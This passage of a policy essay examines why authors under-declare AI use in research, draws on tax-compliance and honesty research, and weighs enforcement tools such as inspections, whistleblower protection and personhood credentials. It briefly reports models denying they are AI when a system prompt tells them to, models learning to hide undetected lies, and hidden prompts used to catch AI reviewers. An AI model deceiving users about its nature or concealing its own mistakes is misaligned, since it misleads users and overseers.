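Not all of the other 39 broke a rule. The method can't distinguish AI drafting from AI polishing, and some journals exempt light polishing. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, for example, requires no declaration for basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. He and Bu also searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, while a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. They didn't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some authors may have submitted their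 papers before the policy existed. Their method may also misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI writing.

These problems would have to be very large to explain the gap. Even if only 10 of the 40 papers needed a declaration, nine of those 10 didn't include one.

### Asking authors directly

Journals get more declarations when they ask each author a question. The JAMA Network's medical journals began doing so in 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared AI use in 2.7 percent of 82,829 manuscripts, and that the rate rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. The BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) reports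 that authors declared AI use in 5.7 percent of 25,114 submissions over the following months. The paper compares this rate with surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers said they used AI, but a researcher who uses AI for some of their work hasn't necessarily used it on a particular paper.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) could make a closer comparison because it ran a detector on its own submissions. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports that the detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and 2,749 of 11,959 (23 percent) in 2024. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be false alarms.

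Alves (2025) covered the congress where Evanko presented the study and reports, in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*, that fewer than 25 percent of authors had disclosed using AI. This presumably refers to authors whose abstracts were flagged, in which case more than 2,000 flagged submissions came without a declaration. Many in the audience doubted the detector. The test on old abstracts addresses part of that doubt, but the detector couldn't distinguish AI drafting from translation or editing, and some people may now write more like chatbots.

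Detectors also miss some AI use that authors declare. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that a detector flagged 11.2 percent of papers in JAMA Network Open as of March 2025, but flagged only 40 percent of those whose authors had acknowledged using AI. If it missed undeclared use at the same rate, about 28 percent of papers involved AI. Perlis and colleagues found declarations in 4.1 percent of submissions to the same journal, so perhaps one user in seven declared it. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods, and one counts submissions while the other counts published papers.

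### Why computer scientists declare more

Disclosure rates are far higher at computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements about AI use in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40 percent of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR has since made a section on AI use compulsory. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027, and none said that AI had not been used.

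| Papers | How authors declare | Share declaring AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers in many fields, 2023–25 | Usually in the paper | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| Submissions to JAMA Network journals, 2023–25 | Answer to a question | 2.7% | Perlis and colleagues |
| Submissions to BMJ Group journals, 2024 | Mandatory disclosure at submission | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | In the paper or a checklist | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
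| Submissions to ICLR 2026 | Separate section of the paper | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Sample of submissions to ICLR 2027 | Compulsory section | 99% or more | Leysen and colleagues |

Some of the difference comes from how researchers counted. He and Bu searched two sections of each paper for statements that AI had helped with the writing. Mohapatra and Pruthi had an AI model search whole papers and checklists for any statement about AI use, and its results matched those of human readers on all 100 papers they checked.

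Disclosure rates also depend on the date, because both AI use and disclosure have grown quickly. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) searched one large database and found 1,221 papers with a visible disclosure up to August 2024 and 4,647 a year later. But disclosure is still far less common in other fields than in computer science. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of an ophthalmology journal, found disclosures in only 28 of 633 articles published between January 2024 and May 2026.

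A compulsory question isn't enough either. If it were, the BMJ Group would have received many more declarations. The author's research field probably matters most. Computer scientists build these tools and tend to be more open about using them, so an author at ICLR has less reason to fear standing out by declaring AI use. The format may also help, because an ICLR author who wants to hide AI use has to write a false sentence into the paper, which takes more effort than answering "no" on a form.

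In the ICLR 2027 sample, almost nobody claimed to have avoided AI once the section was compulsory. This makes it likely that many of the researchers behind the 36 percent of submissions with no statement a year earlier had also used AI but not declared it, though some may have started using it since.

### What a declaration can hide

A high declaration rate shows that authors are willing to admit to some AI use, but it doesn't show that they have described it accurately. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5 percent of the ICLR 2026 statements mentioned editing the paper, 16.1 percent mentioned code and 2.1 percent mentioned generating synthetic data. The 109 computer scientists they surveyed thought disclosure was most necessary for synthetic data and rarely necessary for editing. Editing may be mentioned most because authors use AI for it far more often, but it is also the easiest use to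 admit.

One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, less than 1 percent of the statements, and overlap in authorship didn't explain the repetition. It described a language model as polishing the text and playing no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. The detector Pangram classed the statement as AI-generated. The statement could still be accurate for many of the 95 papers, since polishing is common, but a description copied from another paper gives readers little reason to believe it fits the new one.

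Statements from ICLR 2027 admit to more. Leysen and colleagues sorted 159 of them by the most that the AI had done:

- Writing and other help with the text: 61 papers
- Code: 37
- Help with research, such as interpreting results: 37
- Research work done largely by an AI agent: 24

Many statements were too vague to categorize with confidence. For example, "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or drafting the whole text. The researchers put such statements in the lowest category that fitted. Most authors also wrote that AI had "assisted" them, which could describe almost any share of the work.

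The same study suggests why an author might understate what AI did. The researchers took 150 of the submissions, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI models review the versions. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower ratings on average when it said that AI had done everything.

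In a simulated conference where one AI reviewer made the decisions, significant penalties for disclosing an agent caused 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers to be rejected than a second review alone would have. An author whose agent ran the experiments would therefore do better to declare only some AI polishing than to disclose the agent or leave the section blank. The study is preliminary and used only one wording of the disclosure for most levels of AI use. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether disclosing AI use changes a human reviewer's rating.

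### Why authors keep quiet

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which researchers said they did not disclose about half of their AI use. Among PhD students and other early-career researchers, the undisclosed share was more than three quarters. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be higher.

Some researchers don't declare their use of AI because the rules are unclear. Elsevier exempts grammar checks but asks for a declaration if AI makes substantive changes to sentence structure. An author who asks a chatbot to "fix the English" may get both kinds of change in the same paragraph. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that four major computer science societies all have disclosure policies, but none gives specific guidance on which details to include. In orthopaedics, one study reported 90 percent AI use and 1 percent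 disclosure. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* argues that deliberate non-compliance is unlikely to be the only cause of this gap, and also cites inconsistent rules and detectors that flag too much.

Authors can also forget how they used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who had worked on creative tasks with AI often misremembered a week later which ideas were theirs, and a paper can take months. The researchers built a form that takes authors through each possible use of AI. In a trial with 31 academics, it produced longer and more complete statements without making them less comfortable about disclosing. A form like this helps people who want to be honest, but it can't stop someone from answering falsely.

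Fear of a penalty is another reason not to declare AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people see colleagues who use AI as less competent, and that some authors who disclose it feel ashamed. Mirończuk cites an experiment in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. At the AACR, papers flagged for AI text were much more likely to be rejected before peer review, whether or not their authors had declared using AI. Alves asks whether this reflects bias or poor quality.

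The fear that declaring AI use will count against researchers may be exaggerated in some fields. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when they were told how much of the writing AI had done than when they had to guess. Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, has little sympathy for authors who stay silent out of caution. "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. He also wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as "light editing", which would make it harder for authors to claim that the rules confused them.

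### A promise that someone checked

The hidden phrases at ICML 2026 provided a rare way to check whether individual reviewers kept their promise not to use AI. Agarwal and colleagues assigned the ban on AI only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, but the phrases still caught 506 of them using it. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

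The flagged reviews were about 1 percent of the total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use it must be higher. If half of all reviews came under the ban, the rate would be about 2 percent. Even that would be a minimum, because the trick was easy to evade and was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so it caught only people who had missed or ignored the news.

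Some reviewers who accepted the ban on AI may never have cared much about it. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* let authors insist that nobody use AI to review their paper, but authors who did so and were also reviewers had to be willing to follow the same rule. A reviewer could therefore have accepted the ban mainly to prevent others from using AI to review their own paper.

NeurIPS also used hidden instructions for its 2026 conference. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

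Organisers can't easily use the same trick on authors, because authors don't write their papers from a file that the conference controls. Organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track relied mainly on a detector instead. They decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, for breaking the track's AI policy, and to request evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that the organisers also considered what authors had declared. The paper found that Pangram wrongly classed about 3 percent of short, AI-polished reviews as fully AI-generated. The detector should be much less likely to wrongly flag most of a long paper, unless the author's style keeps misleading it.

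## How honest are people when a false report is unlikely to be caught?

Researchers who hide their use of AI take little risk, and many seem to hide it. But some declare it even when nobody could have found out, so fear of punishment can't fully explain what people report. Economists and regulators have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly in tax and advertising.

### What self-interest predicts

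The standard economic model of rule-breaking goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. In its simplest form, a purely self-interested party obeys a rule if

*d* × *F* > *G*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer could save $100,000 by reporting a safety test it never ran, and the fine is $1 million, the most California's SB 53 allows for one violation. The developer will run the test only if the chance of detection is above 10 percent. At 1 percent, the expected fine is $10,000, so the actual fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the lie. Lawmakers can't keep raising fines as detection gets worse, because a company can't pay more than it has.

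Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended the model in 1994 to laws that reduce the penalty for people who confess. A self-interested offender confesses only if the reduced penalty is no more than the expected penalty for keeping quiet, *d* × *F*. In the example, the developer would pay up to $100,000 to confess if the chance of detection were 10 percent, but only $10,000 if it were 1 percent. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that an authority that sets the reduced penalty at about this level deters as many offences as before, without having to investigate anyone who confesses. But as *d* approaches zero, offenders will confess only if the reduced penalty is almost zero, and the rule then deters almost nothing.

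The same reasoning applies when disclosing AI use isn't an admission of wrongdoing but an author expects it to hurt their paper's chances. That expected loss works like the reduced penalty. When hiding AI use is nearly safe, even a slight stigma is enough to keep a self-interested author from disclosing it.

### Income that someone else also reports

A Danish experiment was an unusually good test of the model. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

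Danish taxpayers hid well under 1 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported to the tax authority, but roughly 40 percent of the income that only they reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was low.

The audits and the letters made people declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported. Becker's model can explain both results. A false figure for wages contradicts the employer's figure, so taxpayers already expect the authority to notice it, and a threatening letter doesn't make detection seem more likely. Most Danes seem to be unable to cheat rather than unwilling.

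The United States shows a similar pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the share of income that taxpayers misreport, depending on what the tax authority learns from others:

| What third parties do | Income misreported |
|---|---|
| Report it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Report it but don't withhold tax | 6% |
| Report little or nothing, as with many sole traders | 55% |

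The last group accounts for $179 billion of the $696 billion in tax that Americans failed to pay voluntarily and on time for 2022. These were still the latest official estimates in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The misreporting rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumes that behaviour hasn't changed since. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it produced the estimates, also wants better measurement of the evasion that audits miss.

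The 55 percent is a share of income, not of people, so a minority who hide nearly all their income could account for much of it. Some of it is error, since a sole trader can lose receipts or misunderstand which expenses count. In September, the GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated that fraud costs the federal government $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, used different methods and years from the IRS, but even its upper figure is less than half of the 2022 gap. A count of missing declarations likewise includes authors who forgot or misunderstood the rule along with those who lied.

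### Games in which nobody can catch a liar

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this confusion because participants know the true answer. In a common design from Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), each person rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid according to that number. The experimenters can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how much the group lied by comparing its average report with the average expected from honest people. This is much like estimating how much AI text a collection contains without knowing which texts are AI-made.

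Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which people privately saw a random outcome, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. The more than 44,000 participants, from 47 countries, gave up on average about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point reported on a die paid $1, an honest group would earn $3.50 per person and a group that always reported a six would earn $6, so this result corresponds to about $4.13. The pattern held when the payoffs were 500 times larger and when people reported up to 50 times.

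The average combines people who behaved very differently. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39 percent of their participants were fully honest and about 20 percent lied as much as they could. Many others lied a little, such as by claiming the second-best-paid number. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments and concluded that people hold back from lying because they want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest helps explain the small lies, because reporting the best-paid number looks suspicious. An author who admits to using AI to polish the text but doesn't mention that an AI agent ran the experiments may be making a similar compromise.

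The tax figures look much worse than the results of these games, but the two measure different things. A participant in a die game reports one clear number they have just seen, while a sole trader makes hundreds of entries, some of them debatable, and has years to learn which false ones go unnoticed. Someone who would never invent a number may still call a family dinner a business expense. Rules that exempt "light editing" by AI leave similar room for convenient interpretations.

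### Advertisements without a label

Influencers' duty to label advertising is probably the closest parallel to AI labels. EU consumer law requires influencers to disclose when they earn money or other benefits from promoting a product. In the European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024), authorities in 24 European countries checked 576 influencers and found that 97 percent posted commercial content, but only 20 percent systematically disclosed it as advertising.

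Some of the other 80 percent disclosed their advertising inconsistently or in vague words such as "collaboration". Even an influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten wouldn't count as systematic. The fuller results on the website of ICPEN, an international network of consumer agencies, show that 38 percent of influencers didn't use the platforms' disclosure labels. The authorities marked 358 of the 576 for further investigation.

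Disclosure was this poor even though outsiders could often tell that a post was commercial, which is much easier than telling that a picture is AI-made. The check may also have missed paid recommendations that looked like ordinary enthusiasm.

An influencer breaks this rule by leaving something out, whereas a participant in a die game has to state a false number. Many people probably find it easier to stay silent than to lie. People can also break most AI labelling rules and many journals' declaration rules by saying nothing, though not at ICLR, where a section on AI use is compulsory.

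### Do promises make people more honest?

If people dislike lying, a well-timed reminder to be honest might reduce it. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a statement of honesty before starting instead of at the end. One of their three experiments used mileage figures that customers had supposedly reported to a car insurer. Several government agencies adopted the idea, which costs almost nothing.

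Signing an honesty statement before filling in a form, rather than after, doesn't appear to make people more honest, although a 2012 paper reported that it did. In 2020 the original researchers and two others, Kristal and Whillans, published six new experiments with almost 5,800 participants and found no benefit from signing first. The next year, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted it.

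That research compared two places for a signature. The evidence is more encouraging on whether making a promise is better than making none. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*, tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected. The 21,506 participants, from the UK and the US, played an online tax game. They did tasks for money and then had to report their earnings, which gave them a reason to lie (Young, 2025, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly*).

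Ten of the 21 oaths increased tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor lay people correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so a journal adding one should test the wording first.

An oath is easy enough to be worth trying, but it wouldn't get most people to follow a rule they now ignore. In the rough estimate for JAMA Network Open, about one AI user in seven declared it. If an oath added 8.5 percentage points, that would rise to 23 percent. The real effect could easily be smaller, because participants in the game took the oath shortly before reporting and had little money at stake, while an author may be protecting months of work.

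### When enforcement stops paying

In Becker's model, the enforcer wants people to obey, but a platform that earns money from AI content may not. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform like YouTube that requires creators to label AI content and takes a share of their revenue. Each creator can make something without AI, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. A label puts off some viewers, and it hurts some creators more than others. A creator who hides AI use avoids this loss unless the platform detects it. If it does, viewers see the label anyway and trust the creator less, and the platform imposes a penalty.

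A creator who uses AI earns more by hiding it if

*d* × (*q* × *s* × *t* − *F*) + (1 − *d*) × *q* > *q* × *s*

Here *q* is the quality of the AI content, with human work set at 1. The content keeps a share *s* of its value when it is labeled, and a share *t* of that remaining value when viewers learn the creator hid the use of AI. As before, *d* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty.

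In the paper's numerical example, *d* is 60 percent and *t* is 0.8. With no penalty, creators then do better by hiding their AI use if a label would cut their content's value by more than about 23 percent. A large enough penalty would make all of them disclose, but it would also discourage some creators from using AI. Once AI content is good enough, that reduces the platform's revenue.

The best penalty for the platform therefore changes as AI improves. With the paper's example values, and assuming that AI halves the cost of production, its formulas give three stages:

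- **AI quality up to about 1.3 times human quality:** the platform deters all hiding.
- **From about 1.3 to 1.9 times:** it keeps a penalty but tolerates some hiding.
- **Above about 1.9 times:** it sets the penalty at zero.

In the last stage, creators must still disclose their AI use, but nobody enforces this, and about 77 percent of them hide it. The platform still detects and labels 60 percent of the hidden AI content, so about 31 percent of everything on the platform is unlabelled AI work.

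In this model, the platform gives up on penalties because enforcement costs it revenue, even though the detector never gets worse. Better detection would only postpone this. With the example values, raising the chance of detection from 60 to 70 percent would delay the last stage until AI reached about 2.4 times human quality. Wu and colleagues also find that once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit, and the platform would prefer no disclosure duty if it were free to choose.

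This model is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on data from a real platform. It assumes that content creators care only about money, while the die games suggest that many real creators would disclose even if they earned less by doing so. The model also leaves out governments. India's threat of legal liability, for example, gives platforms a reason to enforce labels even when labels reduce their revenue.

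### What carries over to AI rules

The evidence on individuals applies most directly to authors, reviewers and students. It suggests that some will tell the truth even when nobody checks, which can make a declaration informative. Suppose half of a journal's authors use AI. If three quarters of them declare it, an author who declares no AI use has a 20 percent chance of having used it. If only one in seven declares it, the chance is 46 percent, and the editor learns almost nothing from the declaration. Editors can't predict from research on lying which case their journal is in, because that also depends on how clear the rule is and what authors think they will lose by being honest.

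None of these experiments tested a company, and a company can produce a false report without any employee telling an obvious lie. One team might choose the most flattering test, and another might summarise its results in good faith. Becker's model may fit companies better than individuals, since companies have lawyers to estimate the risk and investors who expect a profit.

But a large company also has employees who could report it. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much* that big employers rarely help their staff cheat on tax because they need accurate business records, and any employee who sees those records could show them to the government. In the earlier example, the developer needed a chance of detection above 10 percent to be deterred. If 11 employees know about the invented safety test, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it,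 the chance that at least one does is 10.5 percent. This deterrent is weaker in a small company and absent for an author working alone. It also depends on accurate records, so employees have little to reveal if their company never investigates its agents' behaviour.

A model has no money to lose, so a fine can only influence the company that trains or deploys it. Developers can penalise false reports during training only when they detect them, so a model may learn to avoid the lies its developer notices and keep telling the others.

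People's reluctance to lie is also a poor guide to how models behave. It persisted across 47 countries and very different stakes, whereas a single line in the system prompt made most of the best models in *RealityTest* stop admitting that they were AI. When thousands of people write reports, the honest people partly make up for the liars. But a company may use one model to write thousands of reports, and if that model tends to leave out its own mistakes, the same omission can appear in all of them.

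## What can enforce a rule when detection no longer does?

Danish taxpayers rarely hide their wages, because their employers report the same figures. Regulators could enforce some AI rules in a similar way, using evidence from a better-informed company, records or employees, or proof that a user is a person. Lawmakers can also punish false declarations, or write rules that apply whether or not AI was used.

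### Duties on a party that already knows

An employer is a good source of information for the tax authority because it knows what it paid its workers and gains little by hiding it. Few companies both know whether AI was used and gain little by hiding it.

Payment firms can provide something close to an independent check when an agent shops for someone. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking what agents are allowed to do, describes several industry systems for such purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and the system returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. In a dispute, a regulator could compare the agent company's account with these records. But an agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like any other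 customer, and an agent that only reads or posts leaves no payment record.

Cloud hosts know who rents their computers and how much computing each customer uses. But a host would have to read its customers' data to learn whether a model running on those computers is posing as a human. It would also know nothing about a model that someone runs at home.

Model providers usually know the most. Gausen and colleagues note that labels on chat windows are hard to enforce because the companies using a model may be spread across many countries, with no central platform to audit. Inspecting the few providers would be easier, but a provider has more to hide than an employer reporting wages, since some of its paying customers want bots that pass as human. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva argue that a provider can't prove it meets the EU's marking duty by declaring its own labelling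 scheme sound, and that an independent party must be able to verify the marks. Without such a check, a rule that moves the duty to the provider still depends on self-report.

### Records and surprise inspections

A publisher that claims an editor reviewed every AI-written article can invent the evidence if an investigator gives it a month's notice. Inventing evidence is harder if the law requires the publisher to record each review when it happens and an inspector can arrive unannounced. The publisher would then have to falsify records every day without knowing which ones the inspector will pick.

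The inspector only needs to read a small random sample. If 5 percent of reviews have no genuine record, checking 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the publisher has 1,000 articles or 100,000.

To stop a company from rewriting old logs, the law could also make it send the regulator a hash of each day's log. The regulator can't read the log from the hash, but can later use the hash to check that the log hasn't been changed. A matching hash doesn't show that a review recorded by an editor took place, so an inspector also needs separate records, such as the article's edit history and the editor's working hours.

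Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and order corrective measures, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A request for documents gives the company some warning. The national authorities that enforce most of the act's other duties can inspect premises unannounced under the EU's general market surveillance law, but the act doesn't yet require many of the records they would want. For example, the logging duty for high-risk systems has been postponed, and won't apply until August 2028 to AI built into products that already have safety rules, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

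Inspection suits organisations with premises and a steady flow of similar decisions, but not a lone author. A journal could ask for a paper's version history, but an author can create a natural-looking history by retyping a chatbot's draft.

### Employees who report their employer

If a company falsifies its logs, some of its employees probably know. Whether they report it depends largely on what they would lose.

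In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount his case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They say that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little protection.

California's SB 53 now protects some whistleblower reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of the law, including a large developer's false statement about its safety measures. If a danger breaks no rule, the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

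The statute, as published by FindLaw, makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

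The protection doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although Irregular, an outside tester, noticed one of the 2026 incidents. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages. At the federal level, Sayidali and colleagues favour a Senate bill that would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. A version that two senators proposed in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors.

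The EU's whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to a guide Koivula and Koch wrote before that date, it protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers can report to their company or to an authority. They can go public if neither responds properly within three months, or sooner if the danger is imminent. The AI Office also has its own reporting tool and promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to update their laws. They also weren't sure the directive would cover risks from models used only inside a company, so someone who warned about agents escaping during an internal test might not be protected.

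Neither SB 53 nor the directive pays whistleblowers, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. Koivula and Koch credit its programme with more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. Rewards work best where penalties are large, and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. Thirty percent of that would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. Rewards can also attract weak or malicious reports, which take up investigators' time.

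### Proving that a user is a person

Instead of looking for AI, a website can ask its users to prove that they are people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set out how this could work without revealing anyone's name in *Personhood credentials*. One common way to build such a system has four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government agency, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for instance by meeting them or examining a passport.
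2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a code, which serves as a pseudonym. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces the site that a trusted issuer signed the secret behind the code, without revealing the secret or whose it is.
4. If the person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the site can refuse. A different site gets a different code, so the two sites can't match their users.

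Adler and colleagues require that the issuer can't trace where people use their credentials, even by working with the websites. They argue that AI can't obtain a credential because it can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography.

The proof shows only that a person once enrolled and that their secret is present now, not who is typing. If the holder logs in and hands the session to an agent, the site receives the same proof. Adler and colleagues expect that if sites don't limit accounts per credential, "authentication farms" will emerge, where people verify accounts and pass them to AI.

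World, an iris-scanning company formerly called Worldcoin, offers an AgentKit that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents, Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. The supported agents include Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Delegation is useful to a shop that wants a real customer behind every agent, but not to a forum that wants people to write their own posts.

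People may also sell their credentials. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* mentions allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their World IDs. Worldcoin later tested a selfie check to make sales and theft harder, as Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. But someone who passes the check can still use a chatbot to write all their text.

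Limiting the number of accounts is still worthwhile. If renting someone's credential costs $20, 1,000 fake accounts cost $20,000. That would put many spammers out of business, but a well-funded political campaign could afford it.

Usually, the only way to establish that someone worked without AI is to watch them. A university can hold an exam in a hall and ban devices, but this requires rooms and staff, and a student may still smuggle in an earpiece. The exam also tests what students can write in two hours rather than in a month. A journal can't supervise a year of research, though it could ask authors to explain their work in a live interview.

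### Rules that apply whoever acted

A scammer who tricks a lonely person out of their savings commits fraud whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages, so the investigator must prove the deception but not the use of AI. A law against knowingly publishing false information about polling stations would cover a fake image of a flooded polling station, whether someone generated it on a home computer or painted it by hand.

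The same approach works for harmful decisions. A retailer in New York can avoid a bias audit by claiming its recruiters make the hiring decisions, but discrimination law applies either way, and an investigator can compare how often the retailer hires people from different groups. New York's attorney general also has authority over fraud, hacking and privacy violations, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), and can use it before the state's new AI law takes effect in January.

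Small differences in wording can make a rule depend on self-report again. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human", which avoids arguments about whether a model can have criminal intent. But the definition covers such conduct only if no human meaningfully supervised the model. LawAI notes that it therefore excludes attacks that a person directs, however large. Investigators would have to find out whether someone was supervising the model, and perhaps only the user knows.

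These rules mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they don't protect people who just want to know what they are talking to. Someone who confides for months in a "friend" that turns out to be a chatbot may have lost no money and have no claim. A company can also say it never meant its agent to deceive anyone. Lawmakers could make companies liable for their agents' actions regardless of intent, much as employers are often liable for their staff, but this would also discourage companies from offering some useful agents.

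### Penalties still need a chance of exposure

In Becker's model, even a huge penalty deters nobody if there is no chance of exposure. A journal could create that chance by interviewing authors.

Suppose hiding AI use is worth $2,000 to an author. A journal interviews 2 percent of its authors about how they worked and catches half of those who lied. An author who lies then has a 1 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to cost the author more than $200,000 to deter lying. If the journal interviews 20 percent of authors, the penalty only has to cost more than $20,000, and a retraction and the damage to a career might cost that much.

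Time can also raise the chance of exposure. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a co-author, leak or lawsuit reveals a lie, the chance over ten years is about 18 percent. Lawmakers can use this by keeping false declarations punishable for longer. A longer period won't deter a company that expects to be bankrupt next year. Very harsh penalties may also lead honest people to protect themselves with vague statements such as "AI may have been used", which give readers no information.

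### Redesigning a dating app's rule

Suppose a dating app asks new users to tick a box that says, "I am a real person and I write my own messages." A scammer who runs 200 profiles with AI agents ticks it 200 times. The app could redesign the rule in five steps:

1. **Limit accounts.** Each account needs a personhood credential, and each credential opens one account. The scammer now needs 200 people to lend theirs.
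2. **Allow declared agents.** Users can let an agent write for them if the profile carries a label. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right of this kind, on condition that the user can revoke the agent's access, remains the account holder and gives the agent no powers they lack themselves. Honest users then have an alternative to lying, although the label may cost them some matches.
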